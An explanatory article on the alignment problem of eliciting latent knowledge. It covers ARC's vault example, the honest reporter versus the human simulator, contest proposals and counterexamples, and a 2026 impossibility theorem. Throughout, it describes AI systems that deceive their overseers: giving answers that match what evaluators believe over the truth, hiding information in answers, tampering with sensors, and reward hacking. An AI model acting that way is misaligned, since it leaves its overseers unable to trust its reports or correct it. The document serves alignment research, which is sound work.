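# Positions since 2022 on whether an AI's latent knowledge can be elicited

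## What is the human simulator, and why did the proposed fixes fail?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report honestly what it knows, including facts its trainers cannot check. It is an open problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend. A model that predicts the world well must hold a lot of information about it, much of which never appears in its output. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in this form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an alignment theory group. For each training method they considered, they described a case where the trained model could give false answers despite holding the true ones. Researchers still disagree about what to conclude. Some see a sharper statement of a solvable problem, some think the programme misses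 the main difficulty, and a 2026 paper proves one version of the problem impossible to solve.

### The diamond in the vault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors, locks and motors that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI does. The core of that AI is the predictor, a model that forecasts camera footage from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate samples of forecast footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for the action sequence whose forecast the second model would rate highest.

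Some action sequences keep the diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or hack the camera and produce footage that looks just as good. A person who sees only the footage cannot tell these apart. But the predictor's internal state must differ between them, because the predictor could not have forecast that the diamond would stay on screen after the theft without some representation of the hacked camera, which is the latent knowledge in question.

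Christiano and colleagues do not formally define "knowing". Their working criterion is that the model correctly predicts an event's visible consequences and understands language well enough to follow the question, but still gives an answer that denies the event. They also limit themselves to plain questions with unambiguous answers, which they call narrow elicitation. This includes asking whether the diamond is in the room, but not whether something assembled atom by atom counts as a real strawberry.

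The obvious way to elicit the knowledge is to attach a reporter, a second output branch that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about it. The trainers let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, and adjust the reporter until its answers match people's answers. They then hope for easy-to-hard generalisation, meaning that the reporter will also answer correctly in cases nobody can check. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, since the predictor already represents what is happening and the reporter only needs to put it into words.

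But two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator answers according to what the predictor knows. The human simulator uses only the forecast footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that belief as its answer. Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator | Can people label it correctly? |
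|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | Diamond in place | **Yes** | **No** | No |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which cannot go into the training set because people would label it wrongly. They give the same answers on all the reliable data, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and the data does not determine which of them training will produce. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse, because the human simulator copies each mistake and so scores better than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set mistakes aside, because they thought careful labelling could make them rare enough and that the tie in loss was a more basic obstacle.

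The same problem arises without cameras. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes it in a chatbot that learns from a list of approved answers. Even if the list contains no errors, training on it doesn't favour telling the truth over telling the questioner what they believe is true.

### Builder, breaker and the worst case

ARC studied the problem by playing a game on paper. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible world in which the method would produce a bad reporter. The builder may object that this world is incoherent or that the method would work there. If the objection fails, the builder must propose another method.

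Under ARC's worst-case standard, a method counts as a solution only if nobody can tell a coherent story in which it fails, so the breaker's world does not have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues defended this strict rule by arguing that a method might work on human-level systems and break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. They also thought it would make research faster, because a round on paper takes far less time than an experiment.

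The rule limits how much the failures below can show. A counterexample establishes that a method could fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues allowed that ELK might turn out to be easy in practice. Even a long run of failed methods doesn't prove that every method fails.

In most of the breaker's worlds, both the AI and the human are simplified to reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depends on which. Given the variables one can observe, one can compute probabilities for the rest. The human's net might contain a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator is a function from the predictor's net to the human's. The human simulator carries over only the footage and the actions,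 and infers everything else within the human's net. Real neural networks are much messier, but ARC replied that the mess would probably not make honest reporting any easier, so a method that fails in the tidy case is unlikely to be a solution.

### Better-informed labellers, and ontology mismatch

One possible fix for people's inability to label hidden thefts is to have a trusted person run the vault, try to fool other people watching, and then write the labels. The camera's software may have a hundred flaws. The operator thinks of three and exploits flaw 9, while the observers happen to check flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notice nothing. A reporter that simulates an observer then gives the wrong answer and is penalized.

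The breaker responds with a better simulator that draws the best conclusions anyone could draw using human concepts, so in effect it checks all hundred flaws. This simulator fits the operator's labels perfectly and fails only later, when the AI exploits some property of transistors that no human knows about.

So the builder gives people AI assistants who help them learn more, and generously assumes that the assistants are honest. The objection is that this may take too much computation. ARC wanted a competitive solution, one that needs only slightly more computation than training the same AI with no safety measures, because otherwise somebody will have an incentive to build the dangerous version that needs less. Gradient descent, the automatic procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters, might pick up some facts with far less computation than any process that ends in human understanding.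 Christiano and colleagues compared a model that predicts how a protein folds with one that can also explain why it folds that way, which could take much more computation to train. Within ARC's limit, then, the predictor may have latent knowledge that even the assisted humans lack, and a simulator of those humans will not report it.

The third attempt, imitative generalisation, searches directly for the change to the human's picture of the world that would let people predict the footage best, and has them adopt it. But the picture that predicts best may not include diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could forecast the footage very well and still have no idea how to answer a question about the diamond. ARC calls this problem an ontology mismatch, meaning that the AI models the world with concepts that don't line up with human ones. In the standard example, people think in terms of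 solid objects while the AI represents atoms. Christiano and colleagues were more worried about messy cases, in which the AI's internal structure doesn't resemble anything a person would call a concept.

This made the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doubt that data alone could solve the problem. In early 2022, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the rules for a public contest, advised entrants that they would probably have to "open up the black box" and make the training loss depend on the model's structure as well as its answers.

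### Penalties on complexity and computing time

The simplest way to do that is to add a penalty. Training then minimises

total loss = error in the answers + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Since the two reporters make the same errors on the training data, namely none, training selects whichever has the smaller penalty. The builder's task is to find a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

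A penalty on complexity favors the human simulator over the honest translator once the predictor's model is large enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator only needs to specify where each human concept sits in the predictor. But the simulator's description stays the same length as the predictor grows, because it depends only on the human's model. The translator's description gets longer as the predictor's model gets larger and stranger, and Christiano and colleagues saw no obvious upper bound on that growth, so at some size the translator becomes the more complex of the two.

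They checked the argument on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by three simple rules. In their example, people see only coarse counts of live cells and have learned that certain blobs drift diagonally and others flicker. The predictor tracks individual cells, so a translator has to store the exact cell pattern behind each kind of blob, which takes parameters in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The parameters needed for the people's rules of thumb about blobs grow more slowly, so with large enough blobs, simulating the people takes fewer parameters than translating for them.

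Penalising computing time meets much the same objection, though the builder has a better case here. The simulator must run inference through the human's model to answer even one question, whereas the translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. Yet if the predictor's net has, say, ten trillion variables and the answer depends on a large share of them, just reading them may take longer than simulating a person. The builder could try to fill the training set with questions that require very hard inference from the simulator. Questions about encrypted messages would be hard enough, but the translator presumably couldn't answer them either. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they could not rule out some cleverer dataset, so this counterexample is less complete than the one against penalising complexity.

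One refinement would penalise the reporter for relying on late, "downstream" results. The predictor works out the theft first and the final footage last, so a reporter that needs the footage would be penalised. The counterexample is a robber who first hacks the camera so well that no one will ever notice, and who will steal the diamond only if the hack succeeds. Once the hack is in place, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet settled whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, and in this case it stops early with a false "yes". Several contest entries tried to limit how many of the predictor's internal values the reporter could read, and those that let the reporter choose which values to read ran into nearly the same counterexample.

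### Rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's state

Unlike the direct translator, the human simulator gives the same answers in two worlds with identical footage, even if the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. Many contest entrants proposed to exploit this difference by rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a simple counterexample. People who watch the footage are still unsure what happened in the vault, and the reporter can pick one of the possibilities they consider at random, using the predictor's internal state as the seed. Its answers then vary as much as required, but the variation has nothing to do with what actually happened, so the reporter is still a human simulator.

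A better version rewards answers for being *useful*. The trainers give the reporter's answers to a second AI with limited computing power, which has to guess the predictor's internal state or carry out some other task, and they reward the reporter when the second AI does well. Random answers should be of little help to it. More of the named prize-winners belong to this family than to any other. The first counterexample is steganography, in which the reporter passes information through its choice of words while the plain meaning of its answers stays false. The builder can respond by allowing only a few fixed answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. The reporter can then hide information in its answers about matters the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Banning irrelevant questions does not prevent this, because whenever tampering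 is possible the footage also leaves a good deal open about the vault, including whether any tampering took place. ARC conceded that efficient encoding of this kind was a substantial extra assumption, so it gave these proposals prizes.

### Extra sensors and hypothetical sensors

Another group of proposals, from David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and others, would give people a better view. One could install extra cameras or microphones, never ask the predictor to forecast their readings, and show those readings to the people who write the labels. They would then catch some thefts that fooled the first camera.

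Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that the reporter can respond by simulating a person who sees all the sensors. It has to guess which extra sensors exist, but it may be able to infer that from the forecast or the owner's past behaviour, and the extra work is small.

One could also train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description, then ask it for the readings of a thousand imaginary sensors. But all of its training examples come from real sensors, so a well-informed model may treat the description of a nonexistent one as evidence that something odd has happened to the dataset, and base its prediction on that instead of working out what the sensor would have recorded. Even perfect readings might not be enough. ARC imagined swarms of tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and imitate them so well that a person who cracked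 an egg would hear the crack and see the yolk.

Another proposed fix looks for shared steps, assuming that a plan for invisible tampering will resemble some plan for visible tampering, which people could recognise. The breaker's counterexample is an AI that first installs a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any small change to the plan then leads to no tampering at all. The example is contrived, and ARC said it was claiming only that such failures are possible. It did not try to estimate how probable they are.

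### Consistency checks

All the human simulators described so far treat each case separately. If the trainers compare answers across many cases, they may find patterns that honest answers would not produce. Christiano and colleagues worked through a numerical example of one such pattern.

A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Suppose that repeatedly accessing the same location in memory, which looks harmless, has a 49% chance of corrupting the camera, and that the vault separately has a 1% chance of stopping the robber. The predictor has learned both probabilities. People can see the memory access but do not understand its significance, so they put the chance of tampering at 1%. After the memory access, the diamond looks safe in about half of the predictor's forecasts, while people would have expected it to look safe in 2%.

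The human simulator has to explain the reassuring footage in human terms. To a person, "the vault stopped him" and "the camera is corrupted" seem equally likely explanations, and either one is enough. So across many forecasts the simulator reports tampering about 25% of the time, a safe diamond about 25% of the time, and almost never both, although two unrelated events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a safe diamond 1% of the time, and both roughly 0.5% of the time, as expected for unrelated events. The negative correlation reveals the simulator, and the trainers can penalise it.

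A more elaborate simulator gets around this fix. It starts from the ordinary simulated answers, searches for groups of facts where such a correlation would appear, and shifts its answers until the correlation disappears. Choosing the direction of each shift requires identifying where the human picture of the world is wrong, and running the full predictor to do this would take a lot of computation. But if the predictor's net is a trillion times larger than the human's, an intermediate model only twice the size of the human's could reveal the same errors with very little computation.

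Christiano and colleagues called their general argument here "very far from watertight", and they thought some consistency check might give honest answers a large advantage in computing time. They were most excited about examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent, whether because the predictor's structure makes them so or because the reporter searched for consistent answers. They could not precisely define such a "reason", and ARC's later work on heuristic arguments addresses that question.

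### The prize of 2022

ARC ran a public contest on the problem in January and February 2022. The rules listed the features of the breaker's worlds found up to then, including severe ontology mismatch, a human model that takes little compute to simulate, and tampering that no later action can expose. ARC would pay at least $5,000 for a proposal that worked in a world with all of these features at once, or that showed some of them were impossible, even if ARC could break the proposal with a *new* counterexample the next day. The rules explicitly did not require a full solution to win.

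The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The rules had offered up to $50,000 for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new insight to break, but no award exceeded $20,000. ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries but found that most explored approaches it had already thought of, which under the rules could earn only an intermediate sum.

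Sam Marks received $20,000, the largest award listed in Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, for proposing that a reporter's answers should change only a little when the world changes only a little. For example, a thief might raise a fake screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator jumps from "stolen" to "safe". The proposal won a prize because none of the listed counterexamples covered it, but ARC then defeated it with a new one. If a predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its internal state but greatly changes the world described, so the direct translator's answers would jump instead.

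Another prize-winning idea was to train a sequence of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, starting with one so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer. The Alignment Research Center noted that this resembles a common view among machine-learning researchers, that a model which is honest early in training will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it so. The counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, very different way of modelling the world and gradually relies on it more. Its predictions change smoothly, but an honest reporter needs a whole new translation as soon as the second model appears, and adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler. The reporter would then be honest about some of what the predictor knows and repeat human beliefs about the rest, depending on how the predictor stores each fact.

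## Has anyone proved that latent knowledge cannot be elicited?

Researchers have proved this only for a restricted class of training methods. Unlike a counterexample to one proposal, a proof can rule out a whole class at once, but how much that matters depends on what the class contains. Someone who calls ELK "unsolvable" may be making any of four claims:

- No method that judges an AI only by its answers is certain to produce an honest one.
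- No method of any kind meets ARC's worst-case standard.
- No method meets that standard at a competitive cost.
- No method will work on the AI systems that companies actually build.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Even if judging by answers can never give certainty, a method that also reads the AI's internal state might work. If every method fails in some far-fetched world, one of them might still work in ours. And a method that costs too much for ARC's purposes could be useful if all developers agreed to pay for it. The 2026 proof concerns only the claim about answers, and it relies on an extra assumption.

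### The vault reduced to two bits

In 2022, throwaway8238, a pseudonymous contest entrant with no experience in AI safety, posted an informal argument for impossibility on the forum LessWrong. It reduces ARC's vault to two yes-or-no facts. The "observable" is whether something that looks like the diamond is present, and the "secret" is whether that thing is a fake. The AI can read both facts, people can read only the observable, and the AI has to answer whether the real diamond is there. In this setup, nobody knows how the AI works inside, and the training data can contain only what a person could know.

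The AI should answer "yes" when the observable is true and the secret is false. But any correction that pushes it towards "no" when a diamond is visible applies equally to real diamonds and fakes, because the trainers cannot tell them apart. throwaway8238 wrote three small programs that training might produce. One always answers correctly, another repeats the observable, and the third answers correctly except about one time in a hundred, when it repeats the observable. If the trainers knew that fakes were rare, they could deliberately mislabel some examples to shift the AI's answers, but that would not help in the cases that matter most, where nobody knows how common fakes are. throwaway8238 concluded that "the problem as stated is unsolvable".

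Another forum user replied that the reduction had removed the structure a method could generalise from. In ARC's version, the secret is a sequence of events too complicated for people to follow, but people can follow simpler sequences, and a method might extrapolate from those. With two bits there are only four possible cases, and even if the trainers label three of them correctly, those labels don't make either answer to the fourth more natural.

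The reply is correct about the two-bit vault, but it shows only that generalisation is still possible. It gives no reason to expect training to produce the direct translator instead of the human simulator.

The argument also depends on the AI's inner workings being unknown, whereas ARC had encouraged entrants to make the training loss depend on them. throwaway8238 accepted that this made a difference, answering "No" to whether one can elicit latent knowledge from an arbitrary AI, but "Possibly, tell me more" for an AI built with a particular technique and running on particular hardware. Most of the prize-winning proposals fit this view, because they assume something about the AI's structure. For example, a rule that the reporter's answers should change only gradually requires a way to measure gradual change inside the model. So the two-bit argument is best read as a case against methods that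 treat the AI as a black box.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward, Rapoport and colleagues (2026) turned the claim about black-box methods into a theorem. They used causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with three types of variable. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables describe what the agent does, and utility variables represent its reward. Arrows into a decision variable show what the agent observes before it decides. A policy gives the probability of each decision for each possible observation.

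In their setting the decision is an answer, D, to a question about some variable Y. One diagram, M\*, represents how the world actually works, and another, Mᴬ, represents how the agent takes it to work. An answer is *truthful* if it equals the actual value of Y. It is *honest* if it is the value that the agent considers most likely, so that for every alternative ŷ

Prᴬ(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Prᴬ(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes),

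where Prᴬ is a probability computed from the agent's own model. Honesty in this sense is a best guess, and the agent does not have to report its confidence. If it gives "offside" a probability of 51% and "onside" 49%, the honest answer is "offside".

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with two football referees. The first relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their wrong calls. He is honest but not truthful, and nobody in his position could have done better. The second has linesmen who are always right, but he overrules a correct call because he believes they have taken bribes. He is also honest, but his answer is false because he is wrong about the linesmen.

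Theorem 4.1 covers the case where neither problem arises. If the agent's observations are enough to determine Y, there is a level of capability above which its best guess about Y is always correct, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The proof measures capability by regret, the reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. If regret stays below δ however the probabilities in the environment shift, an earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt implies that the agent's probabilities differ from the true ones by at most Cδ, for some constant C. Because the observations determine Y, the true probability of the right answer is 1, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − Cδ. When Cδ is below one half, that probability is above one half, so the right answer is the agent's best guess.

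This result helps trainers, who usually cannot inspect an AI's beliefs but can check some facts. Where they can check, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones. The theorem holds for almost all diagrams with a single decision and a single utility variable, provided that the best policy depends on the circumstances and that the answer affects nothing except the reward. A reporter whose answers determine what the vault does next might not meet the last condition.

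### Two goals that fit the same training

Trainers can reward answers only in situations they can arrange, but the AI will later encounter others. Friedl and colleagues represent a type of situation as a distribution, a particular setting of the probabilities in the diagram. Ordinary code would be one distribution, and code written to deceive its reader would be another. S is the set of distributions used in training. An agent is *robustly capable* on S if it follows an optimal policy in each distribution in S.

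The paper calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals when pursuing either would produce the same behaviour throughout S. It defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure that can result: an agent that is robustly capable at the intended goal in training competently pursues a different goal in new situations and does very badly by the intended one. An agent that just gets confused in an unfamiliar situation does not count, because it fails through lack of capability.

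Lemma 1 gives conditions under which this can happen, where U is the intended goal and Ũ is the other goal. Training might output an agent that misgeneralises if three conditions hold: training might output any agent that is robustly capable on S, S is ambiguous between U and Ũ, and somewhere outside S every optimal policy for Ũ is very bad for U. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Because the two goals have the same optimal policies on S, this agent is also optimal for U there, so training might output it. Outside S it still follows an optimal policy for Ũ, which in at least one distribution is very bad for U.

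The lemma is not specific to honesty, so to apply it to ELK, Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator, which may be a person or an automated check. The evaluator makes its best guess about Y, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an "evaluation simulator", which extends the idea of a human simulator to include automated evaluators.

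### Code that the engineer cannot check

The paper's example is an AI that judges whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, but the AI will later have to judge adversarial code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose the training set has 1,000 pieces of code, 700 correct and 300 faulty, and the engineer labels every one correctly. The AI then receives 100 adversarial pieces, of which 40 are correct and 60 have a hidden fault. The engineer would approve all 100. The AI can find every fault, but it could have learned either of two policies.

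| | Says whether the code is correct | Says what the engineer would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Training code: answers that match the engineer's label | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Adversarial code: answers that are true | 100 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Adversarial code: answers that match the engineer's opinion | 40 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The policies earn the same reward in training but behave differently on the adversarial code. Asking the engineer to label the adversarial pieces too would make the problem worse, because the honest policy would then lose reward on 60 of them.

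Theorem 5.2 generalizes this example. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some in at least one distribution outside it, and the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, then the strategy may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares a goal that rewards the most likely true answer with a goal that rewards agreement with the evaluator. Because the evaluator is always right in training, both goals reward the same answers there, and the training environment is ambiguous between them. Where the evaluator is wrong, an answer that satisfies one goal fails the other, so the theorem follows from Lemma 1.

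Mistakes in the training labels can break the tie in favour of copying the engineer. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 training examples contain a date-handling fault that the engineer always overlooks. If the AI notices the pattern, the honest policy matches 980 labels and the copying policy matches all 1,000. In the paper's terms the mistake is *learnable*, because the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If the engineer instead mislabelled a random 2% of the examples through inattention, the AI could not predict which ones. The most likely label for each piece of code would still be the correct one, and both policies would match about 980 labels.

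Friedl and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that, under much the same conditions as Theorem 4.1, *every* robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training. The theorem needs no assumption about indifference, because copying the mistakes is the only way to get the full reward. They conclude that such an agent is an evaluation simulator, but the proof concerns only the questions that the evaluator gets wrong in training. An agent that copied the engineer's errors about dates and answered everything else honestly, including the adversarial code, would also be optimal in training. The theorem therefore guarantees some dishonest answers, but not that the agent will defer to the evaluator in new situations.

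Christiano and colleagues had made both points informally in 2021. They still saw little reason to think that they faced an insurmountable obstacle, because they treated the tie as the starting point for further methods. The 2026 paper adds exact definitions and conditions, so readers can check which of those methods the result covers.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 5.2 covers only indifferent strategies, which excludes most proposed strategies. The appendix defines a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, its training algorithm may output either one. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if the developers know of something that makes training favour the honest agent. Penalties on complexity or computing time were attempts to make training do this. The evidence against these penalties comes from ARC's separate counterexamples, which the theorem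 doesn't affect.

The paper's abstract claims more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce honesty. This does not quite follow from the theorem. Gradient descent might have a known tendency to find simpler policies, and in some cases the honest policy might be the simpler one. A training method that relied on this tendency would use only answers as feedback but would not be indifferent. The broader claim therefore needs a further argument that developers can never know of such a tendency in advance.

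The word "may" also limits the result. The theorem gives no probability, so it applies both to a strategy that produces the evaluation simulator every time and to one that produces it once in a million runs. Both strategies fail ARC's worst-case standard, but the difference would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to use a method. Experiments are needed to find out how often training produces each policy, because that depends on how real networks generalise.

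Friedl and colleagues also set ontology mismatch aside, by assuming that the developers and the agent use the same variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. This makes the result more worrying in one respect, because the problem arises even when the AI thinks entirely in human concepts. But it also leaves out the part of the problem that worried ARC most. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world. Until someone answers that, neither their definition of honesty nor the reassuring Theorem 4.1 covers an AI whose model lacks the variable. They make another generous assumption, that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world and goes wrong only for lack of information.

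The theorem does not cover methods that read a model's internal state. The paper defines an agent as a rule that assigns a policy to each distribution, so two networks that always give the same answers count as the same agent, even if their internals differ. The formalism therefore has no direct way to represent a method that examines those internals. Friedl and colleagues take a milder position than their title suggests. They list interpretability methods, which try to work out what a network is computing, as a possible source of feedback for training honest systems. They offer no solution of their own but say they hope to inspire formal proposals for one.

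According to the paper, economists' methods for getting people to reveal private information don't get around the theorem. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the object is worth to you. This works because the winner actually receives the object. A solution to ELK has to produce an AI that answers honestly even when nobody rewards it, so training must shape the AI's goals and cannot take them as given. Scoring rules, which reward forecasters for reporting their real probabilities, have an additional drawback because computing the reward requires the true outcome, which the trainers don't have in ELK.

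*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which appeared two months after the theorem, proposes influencing how a language model generalises by training it under oversight of varying quality. This is meant to make the model draw on its latent knowledge of what an ideal evaluator would want, and act on that knowledge when deployed. In the code example, one could collect verdicts from a student, an experienced engineer and an engineer with a week to run tests, and tell the AI whose verdict to predict. Later one would ask for the verdict of an ideal evaluator.

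This gives the AI more to extrapolate from than a single engineer's labels would. But a policy that takes "ideal" to mean "always right" would give the same answers in training as one that takes it to mean "like the best evaluator in the training data". If the developers have no reason to expect one over the other, the reasoning behind Theorem 5.2 still applies. The method therefore depends on the assumption that models trained this way tend to extrapolate towards the truth, which could be reasonable even though no training score can confirm it.

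### Could a cheap method be impossible?

A proof that no method works with a competitive amount of resources would be much more damaging, because it would also cover methods that read the AI's internal state. Nobody has produced one. In Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano described how every such method could fail. A predictor forecasts reassuring footage in some cases because the diamond is safe and in others because someone will tamper with the camera. These seem to be distinct mechanisms inside the predictor, but there might be no efficient algorithm for telling which one produced a given forecast.

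His closest example comes from number theory. If *n* is a prime number, then for every whole number *a*, dividing *aⁿ* by *n* leaves the same remainder as dividing *a* by *n*. The Fermat test checks this for a randomly chosen *a*. Nearly every number that passes is prime, but a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Someone who knew only the Fermat test might ask an AI to search for a large prime with some unusual property. If that property is rare among primes and common among composite numbers, the AI may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, the vault's owner might search for reassuring footage and get a plan to hack the camera.

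Mathematicians do have better tests that efficiently separate primes from Carmichael numbers, but they did not find them until the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive them automatically from the Fermat test. If sensor tampering were similar but no better test existed, rewarding the reporter for honesty would be useless, because gradient descent cannot find an algorithm that does not exist. Inspecting the model's internals would fail for the same reason. One could even say the predictor does not know about the tampering, in which case there is no latent knowledge to elicit. Christiano thought this would be little comfort, since the AI would still be choosing competent plans that end in disaster.

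He knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known method can efficiently tell apart. Even so, he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. His main reason was that the claim is extremely general, so the failure to find a counterexample is weak evidence for it. He also noted that counterexamples are hard to look for while nobody can say precisely what "distinct mechanisms" means. For the same reason, nobody can yet prove or refute the conjecture.

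The other 80% is not an estimate that ELK is impossible, because developers might be able to exploit some further property of tampering, or make their sensors so hard to fool that doing the task properly is easier than fooling them. Christiano also thought that, even in fairly pessimistic worlds, the difficulty might remain manageable for a long time, possibly until AI systems are well beyond human ability. A related doubt is whether anyone can find the explanations of a model's behaviour that the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) approach requires. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies this as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk, because there is no simple intuitive reason to think it can be done.

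## Why did Christiano stay optimistic, and what did ARC try next?

In December 2021, when he helped pose the ELK problem, ARC founder Paul Christiano gave "perhaps a 50% chance" that someone could solve it in the worst case. He gave a 25% chance that the next year would bring progress major enough to change ARC's whole picture of the problem. He and his two colleagues noted that they held different views on this. A 50% chance is high under the worst-case standard, and he gave it at the end of a report in which every method had failed.

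### Why the failures looked encouraging

ARC had at first thought the hard part was finding any training loss that favours the direct translator over the human simulator. By the end of 2021, several penalties seemed to do this in the simplest version of the problem, and the breaker needed more specialised worlds to defeat them. Christiano and colleagues were therefore no longer sure whether ELK contained a fundamental difficulty or only many technical ones, each specific to a particular method. They thought that if there was a fundamental difficulty, nobody had yet found a counterexample that captured it cleanly, and that finding such a counterexample would be major progress.

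One penalty they thought promising relies on a direct translator being specific to one predictor. For example, it might tell whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. It would produce gibberish if attached to a predictor that stores something else in those variables. The human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Trainers could therefore penalise a reporter according to how many predictors it works with.

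The breaker responds with a reporter that memorises its own predictor. It simulates a human when it recognises that predictor and outputs nonsense otherwise, so it works with only one predictor and avoids the penalty. But memorising the predictor takes few parameters only if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of many atoms obeying a few laws would. Christiano and colleagues suspected that predictors are usually far more complex than reporters, in which case the penalty might work.

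ARC also saw some hope in cases of severe ontology mismatch. Suppose aliens gave us the code that simulates our universe and a program that turns the simulation into video. Discovering that code through ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but working out which parts of the running code correspond to people and tables might take only a few years, and the right match could be obvious once somebody found it. ARC did not count this as a solution, because nobody could say how to confirm a match for an arbitrary predictor.

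These near misses are fairly weak grounds for optimism. Most of the penalties ran into the same problem with very large predictors, which could reflect a series of technical difficulties or a single, recurring fundamental one.

In June 2022, Christiano gave a different kind of reason for optimism in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects alignment to fail. Christiano argued that researchers can learn a lot from experiments before AI becomes dangerous. He thought they could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory, where an AI earns its reward without doing the intended task. If AI systems come to behave well in training only as a means to other goals, he thought there was a more than 50% chance that researchers could study that in advance. He also argued that if an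 alignment method requires understanding a model's internals, researchers can check on today's models whether they have that understanding. Nate Soares of MIRI disputed ARC's programme on other grounds.

### How little an honest AI would have to answer

Christiano was also optimistic because narrow elicitation requires honest answers only to plain questions. In the comments on Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, Ajeya Cotra applied this to a robber who takes the diamond with technology beyond human comprehension. The AI would only have to report that the diamond is no longer in the room, without explaining the technology.

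Christiano and colleagues thought there was a good chance that such answers would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can let their future selves answer the hard questions about what is valuable. Questions such as "Are these people alive and healthy?" should also have clear answers as long as things go well, because something has already gone wrong if it is ambiguous whether somebody is alive.

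The AI has to correctly explain *why* things look normal. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron. An AI that attributes his choice to chance has not failed, because people have no better explanation of how anyone picks a random number. Now suppose she asks for the capital of France and he says "Paris", but somebody has hollowed out part of his brain and installed a machine that produces his answers. People do have an explanation for this kind of answer, that Bob learned it and remembers it, and an AI that gave that explanation here would be plainly wrong.

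Such answers are not enough to tell a powerful AI what to do. ARC's rough proposal for closing this gap was a chain of delegation. A person uses the AI's honest answers to compare possible versions of themselves tomorrow, perhaps one who had dinner and one who missed it, and chooses which to trust with the next choice. That version chooses a successor in the same way, and so on for a long time. The AI then picks its action by predicting what the last person in the chain would think of it. Nobody has to judge the distant future directly, but the chain works only if it is fairly easy to keep people safe and if small errors do not build up. Christiano and colleagues said it was not at all clear that the process leads somewhere good, but they thought the risk was much the same as the one people already face as they grow and change without AI.

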